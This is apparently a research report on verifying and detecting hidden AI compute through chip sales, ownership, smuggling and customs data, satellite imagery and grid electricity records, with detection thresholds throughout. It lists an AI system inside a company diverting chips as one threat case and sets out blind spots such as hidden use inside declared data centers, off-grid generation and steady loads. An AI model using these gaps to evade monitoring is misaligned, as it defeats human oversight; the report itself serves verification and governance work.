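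Independent methods are valuable for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that combining them makes detection more likely. If two independent estimates of the residual each have a standard error of 1 million H100e, their average has a standard error of about 0.7 million, and the threshold falls from 3.3 million to 2.3 million. Averaging two estimates that both start from Nvidia's revenue would lower the threshold much less.

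### Testing again and again

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If an analyst runs twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). Following five independent data series every month would raise that chance to 95%.

To bring the yearly rate back to 5%, each monthly test needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.43%. This raises the multiplier from 3.29 to 4.27, so with a standard error of 1 million H100e, the threshold rises to 4.3 million. But the tests are rarely independent, because an error in an estimate of the total stock is likely to persist into the next month. There may therefore be fewer separate false alarms, but each could last for months. Splitting quarterly sales figures into months adds no new information.

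Testing more often can make slow hidden growth harder to find. According to a Sandia Labs summary, the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech found that when losses continue over many periods, the best test for a fixed false-alarm rate is a single balance over the whole time, ignoring everything in between. The example below assumes an independent error of 300,000 H100e in each month's additions and a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year.

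| Hidden use | Chance that twelve monthly tests flag it | Chance that one annual test flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 H100e added every month | 47% | 97% |
| 1.3 million H100e added in one month | 96% | 35% |

In the first row, the hidden additions total 3.6 million over the year, while the random monthly errors partly cancel. In the second row, errors from the other eleven months obscure the single large addition. Avenhaus and Jaech found that the same applies across space as over time. Dividing the world into regions or companies doesn't help detect hidden use spread across them, although it can help locate it.

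An annual test has the obvious disadvantage that the answer may come a year late. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is a compromise. Each month, the analyst updates a running sum:

**new sum = previous sum + this month's excess − allowance, or zero if the result is negative**

The allowance stops small random errors from building up, and the reset to zero prevents a run of low months from masking a later rise. The analyst raises an alarm when the sum passes a set limit. Suppose the monthly error is again 300,000 H100e, the allowance is 150,000 and the limit is 1.2 million. If a hidden deployment adds 300,000 a month, the sum rises by 150,000 a month on average and reaches the limit after about eight months, when about 2.4 million H100e are hidden. Testing each month separately, with an alarm line at three standard errors, would take nearly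 four years on average to flag the same additions.

*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) explains that a higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. It adds that CUSUM has the shortest possible expected delay in the worst case, but only if the analyst knows exactly how the data behave before and after the change. For AI computing, nobody has records of what the data look like with a large hidden deployment, and the normal pattern keeps changing.

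Steady errors can also mislead CUSUM, because it adds them up. If monthly sales are 1.3 million H100e, any lasting overestimate of more than 150,000, or about 12%, will eventually set off a false alarm. An underestimate can hide a real deployment. A 15% undercount, like Epoch AI's of Blackwell chips, would remove 195,000 a month from the excess. Only 105,000 of the 300,000 hidden each month would then show up, which is less than the allowance, so the sum might never reach the limit.

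### Screening thousands of sites

An analyst can also test individual sites, where a few thousand chips may stand out even though they would be too few to notice in the world total. But testing many sites produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sites contain hidden computing, and a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection. It will flag nine or ten of those 10 sites along with about 500 others, so only about 2% of the alarms will be real. To expect just one false alarm, the analyst would need a rate of 0.01% per site, which raises the multiplier to 5.36 and the threshold at each site by about 60%.

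The false-alarm rate depends on how many innocent sites look suspicious, which can be hard to establish. Parshall, who studies hidden AI training in the United States, estimates that about 943,000 commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, roughly the draw of a 16-chip cluster, so high consumption alone is a poor clue. Constant consumption is a better clue because most businesses use far less power at night, while AI clusters can run around the clock.

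Among buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found that 6 of 796 that were measured had a nearly constant load. In a computer model of the national building stock, only about 8 of 492,000 did. If the measured buildings were typical, a national search would produce about 3,700 false alarms instead of 8. The measured buildings were not a random sample, so the true number is uncertain, but whether inspectors could follow up every alarm depends on it.

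Inspectors could also visit sites at random, and finding a single hidden cluster would show that something was wrong. Parshall considers 131 small clusters hidden among about 235,000 businesses large enough to mask the clusters' power use. Visiting about 5,300 businesses over two years, or 2.25% of the total, would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster, assuming inspectors recognise every cluster they visit. With only 13 clusters, the same chance would require about 24,000 visits a year over the same period, close to the roughly 30,000 inspections that the US workplace safety agency carries out annually.

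## How much could counting chips reveal?

Chip counts work best for finding hardware at an unlisted site, case (a), because somebody must have made and sold every chip there. Analysts can follow chips through production, sale, ownership and installation, and each step adds its own error.

### Production

Very few companies can make AI chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the memory, and one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production. They also think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would have to be so large and complex.

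If they are right, all hidden hardware comes from known manufacturers, and an accurate estimate of those manufacturers' output would include it. But the monitoring they describe follows every chip from the factory to a controlled building, while outsiders see only company totals. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives estimates of the logic, memory and packaging that four leading chip designers use. These build on Epoch AI's sales estimates, so they are not an independent check on them.

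Chinese production is harder to estimate. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000. Epoch AI uses a figure close to the higher one, which it converts to 530,000 H100e. Even a large error in this estimate would be small compared with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

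### Sales

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the organisation splits Nvidia's revenue from AI computing among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, before dividing by price:

**chips sold = AI computing revenue × the model's share of revenue ÷ average price**

In the quarter ending in January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation. Epoch AI estimates that the main Blackwell chip's average price at the time was between $33,000 and $42,000, which implies sales of 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the price uncertainty alone amounts to about 180,000 H100e in one quarter. Prices are hard to estimate because large customers get discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers.

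In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive disclosed totals outside China of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total chip count is only 2% too low, but its total computing power is about 7% too low, or nearly 900,000 H100e, because each Blackwell chip has more computing power than a Hopper chip. The real gap in computing power may be smaller, because some of the Blackwell chips may have been a less powerful variant.

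The close match between the Hopper estimate and Nvidia's figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit that figure. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its code had been using higher prices than intended. Correcting the mistake pushed the estimate above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate almost back to where it had started.

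Counting Google's TPU chips requires more guesswork. Epoch AI uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, to estimate that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. To get a price per chip, it estimates what each one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and about $2,860 at 65%. Both margins are plausible, and the lower one implies over 40% more chips for the same spending.

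In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about these margins and about how quickly Google switched to newer TPUs. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised their estimated computing power by 36%, or about 800,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's chips needed a large correction in the other direction. Epoch had estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, partly by extrapolating from two large data centers, and wrote in a note in its January data that it was "relatively confident" the number was above 2 million. In February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was too high by about 740,000 H100e.

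These three errors give a rough measure of how accurate the sales estimates are. If each error is typical for its supplier and the three are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.86² + 0.82² + 0.74²) ≈ 1.4 million H100e, or 7% of the 20 million sold. One error per supplier is very little evidence, but these are errors that analysts actually made.

### Owners

Epoch AI next divides the chips among owners, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Of 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, it assigns 15.7 million to named companies, 1.12 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to others.

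Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But that stock tripled in 2025, so the amount outside these five companies grew from at most about 2.5 million H100e to almost 6 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to estimate how much could be hidden. They reason that much of the 4.5 million outside the named companies could probably be traced too, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They write "chips", but Epoch AI's figures are in H100e, and a million H100e could be as few as 400,000 Blackwell chips.

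They do not show how they get from 4.5 million to one million, but the reduction can be partly checked. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts corresponded to about 1.7 million H100e, so at the same ratio CoreWeave would have about 760,000. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, or roughly another million H100e.

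If none of those government-backed chips belong to companies already counted, about 1.6 million H100e remain. That remainder includes the chips of all the smaller lawful owners and any hidden chips. A million is therefore a reasonable guess at the untraced amount, but it is not an upper limit, because the sales total could be too low by more than a million.

For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI estimates each owner's share of a total it has already estimated, so the shares always add up to that total, even if a buyer is hidden. The hidden buyer's chips would be counted under "Other" or in another owner's share. To test whether the account balances, an analyst would have to count the owners' chips separately and compare the result with sales.

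### Installation

The sales figures include chips that are not running yet. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating if the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Chips diverted between the vendor and the final owner would look to an outsider like chips awaiting installation.

Cumulative sales had reached 16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2025. If they grew 2.6-fold over the next year, in line with Epoch AI's latest growth figure, they reached about 42 million by the third quarter of 2026. About 33 million of those would be operating if chips start running one quarter after sale, and about 26 million if they take two quarters. Uncertainty about the delay therefore changes the estimate by 7 million H100e, up from 4 million at the end of 2025 because sales have grown.

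Even disclosures can be ambiguous on this point. Amazon described its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips as "landed", which could mean delivered or already working.

Old chips matter much less. Epoch AI does not subtract hardware that owners have retired, and someone could buy it second-hand without the purchase appearing in any sales figure. But Nvidia sold roughly 900,000 A100s, its previous flagship chip, in 2022 and 2023, and together they equal only about 280,000 H100e. Even if their owners had retired and resold all of them, the effect on the total would be little more than 1%.

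### Smuggled chips

Smuggling shows how many chips can leave the lawful market without causing an obvious gap in the world total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI scales this figure up for unreported smuggling, and down for false allegations and chips that never reached China. The result depends heavily on the fraction of smuggling that is reported, which Epoch AI assumes is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Before the downward adjustments, a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million H100e, and a rate of 80% only 350,000.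 Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate from this method is 530,000 H100e.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without going through these sellers. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

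The two methods use some of the same cases, so they are not fully independent. An earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk is not fully independent either. It built on work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose model of the grey market Epoch AI also adapted.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a newer, higher figure, based on SemiAnalysis's data, of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If that figure covers the power of whole data centers, it equals about 1.1 million H100e if the chips were all H100s, or 1.6 million if they were all Blackwells. Either would be in the upper part of Epoch AI's range, although the newer figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

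One of the largest alleged cases came from a comparison much like a balance test. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100e, more than a third of the company's imports but only about 0.5% of the world's stock. A gap that small would be indistinguishable from error in a test of the world total.

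The gap does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips went to China. The comparison also relied partly on inside information, since the number of installed chips came from Nvidia. Megaspeed's ownership records may not show who controls the hardware, either. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners who may have ties to China.

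### Customs records

Customs data are useful because they do not depend on Nvidia's revenue or on estimated prices, and both the exporting and importing countries may record the same shipment, so their records can be compared. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

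The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100e in H100 servers at $35,000 per chip, or about 180,000 H100e in Blackwell servers at $45,000 per chip. As with Megaspeed, comparing two narrow records can reveal an amount far too small to see in the world total. But the two governments may have classified the same goods differently, and the totals do not show which chips were inside the servers.

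Searching for individual shipments gives firmer evidence but covers fewer chips. C4ADS found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 per chip, that is about 540 chips. C4ADS says its total almost certainly understates the problem, because its search covered a six-month window of government records and counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

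In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Chinese companies owned only about 5.5% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise their share to nearly 9%, so smuggling could explain much of the gap between the two figures for China. The comparison is loose, though, because the two datasets cover different periods and foreign companies can own chips located in China.

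Trade data don't track chips after they clear customs. If someone moved chips from a known American data center to an unlisted one, the data would not show it.

### A threshold for unlisted hardware

A balance test for unlisted hardware would subtract known owners' chips from the chips sold, then check whether the remainder exceeds what small lawful owners and smugglers would be expected to hold. Three errors limit what this test can detect.

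| Source of error | Assumption | Standard error (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | The three sales errors above are typical | 1.4 million |
| Small lawful owners | 90% sure that they hold between half and all of the 3.36 million | 0.5 million |
| Smuggled chips | Epoch AI's 90% interval | 0.4 million |

Together these give a standard error of about 1.5 million H100e. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate, the smallest detectable amount is 3.29 times as large, or about 5 million H100e, which is a quarter of everything sold by the end of 2025. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the analyst has counted the known owners' chips without error.

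Company disclosures have since corrected some of the sales errors for 2025. If they halved the first error in the table, the threshold would fall to about 3 million. But each new quarter of sales begins without such disclosures. If all the errors grew in proportion to total sales, estimated at 42 million H100e by the third quarter of 2026, the two thresholds would rise to about 6.5 million and 10.5 million.

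A test that compares chips sold with chips operating also has to allow for the installation delay. If the analyst is 90% sure that the delay is between one and two quarters, a range that spans 4 million H100e, this uncertainty adds a standard error of 1.2 million. It raises the thresholds for the end of 2025 from 3 and 5 million to about 5 and 6.5 million, not counting any error in locating the operating chips.

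The sales and ownership figures are more useful for setting a rough upper limit. Suppose that all of the 1.6 million H100e left after CoreWeave and the government-backed projects were hidden, and that the sales total missed another 2.3 million (1.645 standard errors), also all hidden. Unlisted hardware would then come to about 4 million H100e, four times Koopmanschap and Barten's figure. An analyst could be fairly confident that the true amount was lower, but could not rely on the test to flag it.

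Even this limit leaves out some hardware. The smaller AI chip families that Epoch AI does not count could add as much as 2 million H100e. Epoch AI also does not track gaming graphics cards, some of which can run AI models.

### Chips with a lawful owner

The threshold does not apply to hidden use of the 15.7 million H100e that belong to named companies, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not how they are used. If a customer rented 500,000 H100e from Google under false pretences (case b), or an AI system inside Google diverted the same number (case c), more accurate estimates of sales or ownership would not reveal it.

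Companies' statements about their own computing use are too general to help much. According to Epoch AI, Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Half would have been around 2 million operating H100e at the end of 2025, but that figure combines outside customers' work with business use of Google's own Gemini models.

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest, more than 8 million H100e, probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, recommender systems and other uses, but Epoch AI did not attempt a full breakdown. A hidden deployment could be using a million H100e of that remainder, even if analysts had correctly recorded the sale and ownership of every chip involved.

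## How much could satellite images and electricity data reveal?

Sales figures give a rough count of the world's AI chips but not their locations. Satellite images, building permits and electricity records can show many of those locations, because a large data center needs a building, cooling equipment and a power supply. This evidence is most useful for finding hardware at an unlisted site, case (a). It reveals much less about a hidden user in a building analysts have already mapped.

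### From cooling equipment to a chip count

Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, its researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings by their similarity to an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data center in Ohio.

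Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each.

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment also gives an estimate of a site's power:

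**power of computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

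Epoch AI then converts power into chips:

**number of chips = power of computing equipment ÷ power needed per chip, including its share of the server and network**

Unless a company has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers them from its own estimates of what the owner bought a quarter earlier, so the satellite figures are not fully independent of the sales figures. Computing capacity per megawatt also depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100e, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts and 1.02 million H100e. The Texas site has 57% more capacity per megawatt because it uses different chips, which a satellite image cannot show.

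Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site that it puts at 200 megawatts, that means a range of 143 to 280 megawatts. Its cooling model gave results between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same data.

Some errors have been much larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Extra sources help: Epoch AI had six for the Abilene site, which gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147.

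Estimates of computing capacity also depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true capacity four times out of five at the record-holding sites, and within a factor of 1.5 elsewhere. A factor of 1.3 corresponds to a standard error of roughly 20%. If an operator declared 500,000 H100e at a record-holding site, the standard error would be roughly 100,000 H100e, and an outside analyst would need the undeclared hardware to reach about 330,000 H100e to detect it 95% of the time.

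### How much AI computing has a known location

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) presented the first 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that customers had received by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, and the latest estimate, for 3 December, is 46%.

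| Date | At known sites (H100e) | World total (H100e) | Coverage | Not located (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.5 million | 15 million | about 15% | 12.5 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 5.2 million | 20.2 million | 26% | 15 million |
| 3 December 2026 | about 18 million | about 40 million | 46% | about 22 million |

The amounts in the last row assume that about 40 million H100e were operating, which follows from 2.6-fold annual growth in sales and a one-quarter delay before chips start running. The 96 sites known to Epoch AI provide a rough check on the table. They have 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, which would be about 16 million H100e at the average number of H100e per gigawatt for four of the largest sites. That is close to the table's 18 million.

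Coverage tripled in thirteen months, but the industry expanded so quickly that the capacity without a known location also grew, from 12.5 million to about 22 million H100e. The room for hidden use can therefore grow even while the percentage covered rises.

The 46% estimate is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%, so with a total of 40 million H100e, between 8 million and 28 million have no known location. That range is 20 million wide, as much as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. A test based on site coverage, with 5% false alarms and 95% detection, would also have a detection threshold of roughly 20 million. For the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, an interval equally wide in percentage points would give a threshold of about 8 million.

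Even those thresholds are optimistic, because the analyst would also have to know how much lawful computing is at unlisted sites, and there is certainly a lot. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, concentrates on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also warns that many sites under 100 megawatts are missing and could add up to a significant amount of computing.

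At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, 22 million H100e would fill 220 sites of 100 megawatts each. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts, so the missing computing could easily be in ordinary buildings. Computing that the database has not located is not necessarily unexplained.

The database is better evidence against a single enormous hidden site. Epoch AI thinks few data centers are larger than the ones it has found, but it expects that its list of past record holders is missing at least one and says it may have overlooked a large site outside the United States.

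### How small a site can analysts find?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at known sites but not well suited to finding unknown ones. Even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless their location is already known. Scher and Thiergart add that AI data centers are unlikely to be distinguishable from other data centers by satellite and may be mistaken for other industrial buildings.

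Cooling is the best clue from above, and it becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. The comparison below comes from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | mainly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
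| 100 H100e | 100 kW | ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would be unusual. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container.

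Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They think that even deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out.

The 10-megawatt figure is based on one small test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centers. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

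Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% across the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States would give inspectors 59,000 false leads.

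Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Epoch AI says it misses many sites of up to 100 megawatts, ten times the size the classifier could recognise. Both can be true because recognising a data center in an image takes much less work than checking every building in the world.

A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site at 840 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment in September 2026 and projects about 2,290 by the third quarter of 2028. At the projected ratio, a 10-megawatt site would hold nearly 23,000 H100e.

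### Hidden loads on the grid

Electricity meters can detect far smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall looks for undeclared clusters of 16 H100s, about the largest that could go unregistered under the 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Such a cluster uses 26 kilowatts, enough to supply about 20 average American homes, and represents one-millionth of the AI capacity operating at the end of 2025.

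The simplest test is to look for constant electricity use on the customer's own meter. Parshall measures this by the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak load. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and would be close to 1 for a cluster that never stops. Parshall suggests following up customers who use a lot of power and have a load factor above 0.9. This would easily expose a cluster with its own meter, but not one that shares a meter with a much larger business.

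Parshall designed the test to find hidden training, which can run at a steady rate for months. Inference for human users rises and falls with demand, although AI agents could run all night. Epoch AI says that data centers use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. This suggests that some AI sites would have load factors below 0.9, although a load factor compares average use with peak use, and a site's peak may be below its capacity.

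Utilities can also look further upstream, at the feeders that carry power from a local substation to customers. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, and a typical one carries roughly 6 megawatts over three wires. A 16-chip cluster adds only about 1% to the peak load on one wire. An energy balance can still make the cluster noticeable, and BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, has used this method to find electricity theft.

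An energy balance subtracts customers' meter readings, which removes the load of any AI cluster that pays for its electricity through an accurate meter. It can therefore reveal only clusters that take power without a meter or with one that reads too low. For a paying customer, the load factor is more useful.

Sudden jumps in ordinary electricity use can also cause false alarms. In Parshall's trial on the Caltech campus, these jumps reached 19 to 24 kilowatts about once a day, even with readings averaged over one to two minutes. With eight-second averages, the daily jump was 47 to 51 kilowatts, more than the cluster draws. A bell curve implies a threshold of 12 to 17 kilowatts, which is therefore too low to avoid daily false alarms.

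Parshall's method also detects changes in load but not steady loads. To make the Caltech readings balance, Parshall subtracted a constant of about 77 kilowatts, mostly for transformer losses. Any hidden load that ran steadily would be included in that constant and would show up only when it stopped or restarted. Parshall has not tried the method on a utility's feeder, which may have more than a thousand customer meters that record only every 15 minutes or every hour.

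For commercial AI, the test's main limitation is that it searches only for undeclared computing outside declared data centers, all of which Parshall assumes inspectors already monitor. The test doesn't cover hidden deployments inside declared data centers, whether a customer rents the chips (case b) or someone diverts them (case c), or any of the legitimate growth at those sites. Parshall suggests that combining grid data with power monitoring inside the data centers could limit what can be hidden there, but leaves this to future work.

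The growth this assumption leaves out is far larger than the load of a 16-chip cluster. In May 2025, the Memphis utility was supplying 150 megawatts to xAI's Colossus data center and preparing to supply another 150. That addition would equal the load of nearly 5,800 such clusters.

Parshall also leaves out electricity generated off the grid. At Colossus, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. The utility's meters would not have measured the power these turbines produced.

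The power lines to very large sites are visible from space. The draft treaty notes that aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, and suggests that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask a 20,000-chip cluster drawing about 32 megawatts. That is few enough to check individually. But all these methods need the cooperation of utilities or governments, and a public analyst with satellite images has no access to customers' meters.

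### What the construction boom does to false alarms

New substations and sudden rises in electricity use are now routine because many companies are building data centers, so neither stands out. The Electric Power Research Institute, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, forecasts that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Even if total US consumption stayed the same, the gap between the low and high forecasts would be at least 1.6 times what all US data centers use now, so a very large hidden deployment would fit inside it.

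Large jumps at individual sites are also common. Epoch AI's estimates and projections show nine sites each adding between 68,000 and 370,000 H100e in June 2026, for a total of about 1.5 million H100e. An alarm triggered whenever a site grew by at least 50,000 H100e would have gone off nine times that month, even with no hidden computing.

Construction can also begin before the public knows what it is for. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a satellite image from May 2024 shows two construction yards at a site where the company Khazna later built a data center, but Khazna did not announce the project until October. During those five months, an analyst who treated every unannounced building site as suspicious would have wrongly flagged this one.

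Announced projects can cause the opposite error, because some open late. Khazna first said the 100-megawatt Ajman site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. In April 2025 it announced the steel structures were complete, although an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. An analyst who added the full 100 megawatts to expected demand on the original date would have set the baseline too high for more than a year, by enough to hide roughly 100,000 H100e.

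Requests for electricity can also be speculative. A developer may request power for a project that it later delays or cancels, so the total requested is not a reliable forecast of use. Epoch AI avoids part of this problem by counting planned sites only once construction has started and completion seems likely. Builders still sometimes stop after that point, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

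Forecasts for individual sites can be wrong even when analysts follow the sites closely. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach 1 gigawatt by May 2026. In June it ranked Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center, with 760,000 H100e. A later list of the five largest omits Prometheus, although the fifth site has only 637,000 H100e. Epoch AI must have lowered its estimate or changed which buildings it counts. Either way, its figure for one of the world's best-known data centers fell by more than 120,000 H100e for reasons unrelated to hidden use.

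The dates of changes are also uncertain. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online chart based on Epoch AI's data, marks the dates when someone examined each site and treats the values in between as inferred. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its dates to be right to within three months for record-holding sites and six months for other sites. If 300,000 H100e started work three months earlier than an analyst believed, the account would show a residual of that size for three months, with an innocent explanation.

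### New buildings and new use inside old ones

A large enough new data center is hard to miss for long. Sites in Epoch AI's first database took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 gigawatt, which gives analysts many chances to photograph them. But new activity inside an existing building may leave no trace on the outside.

Computing capacity can grow faster than power use when owners replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI projects that capacity at Google's Omaha site will grow 4.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e, while the power of the computing equipment grows less than 1.7-fold, from 237 to 395 megawatts. An analyst who estimated capacity from power and assumed that the chips stayed the same would expect about 332,000 H100e and miss the other 572,000.

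Owners can also use existing chips more. If average use at all 96 known sites rose from 60% to 80% of capacity, another 3 gigawatts of computing equipment, or about 3 million H100e, would be in use without any new chips or construction. Utilities would record the extra electricity use, but serving more ordinary customers would also increase it.

Heat can show that a data center is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site starts operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such images could help analysts distinguish finished but empty buildings from working ones, which would reduce uncertainty about how long chips wait for installation.

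Thermal images would still not identify the user. Epoch AI often does not know who uses a data center or how much of it they use, because cloud companies keep many rental agreements secret. It marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of the Omaha site. It lists no user for a CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, which it expected to reach 250,000 H100e by mid-2026. If a hidden customer rented half of the Denton site, the building, cooling and electricity bill could look the same as if a lawful customer had rented it.

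## How much could usage, revenue and rental prices reveal?

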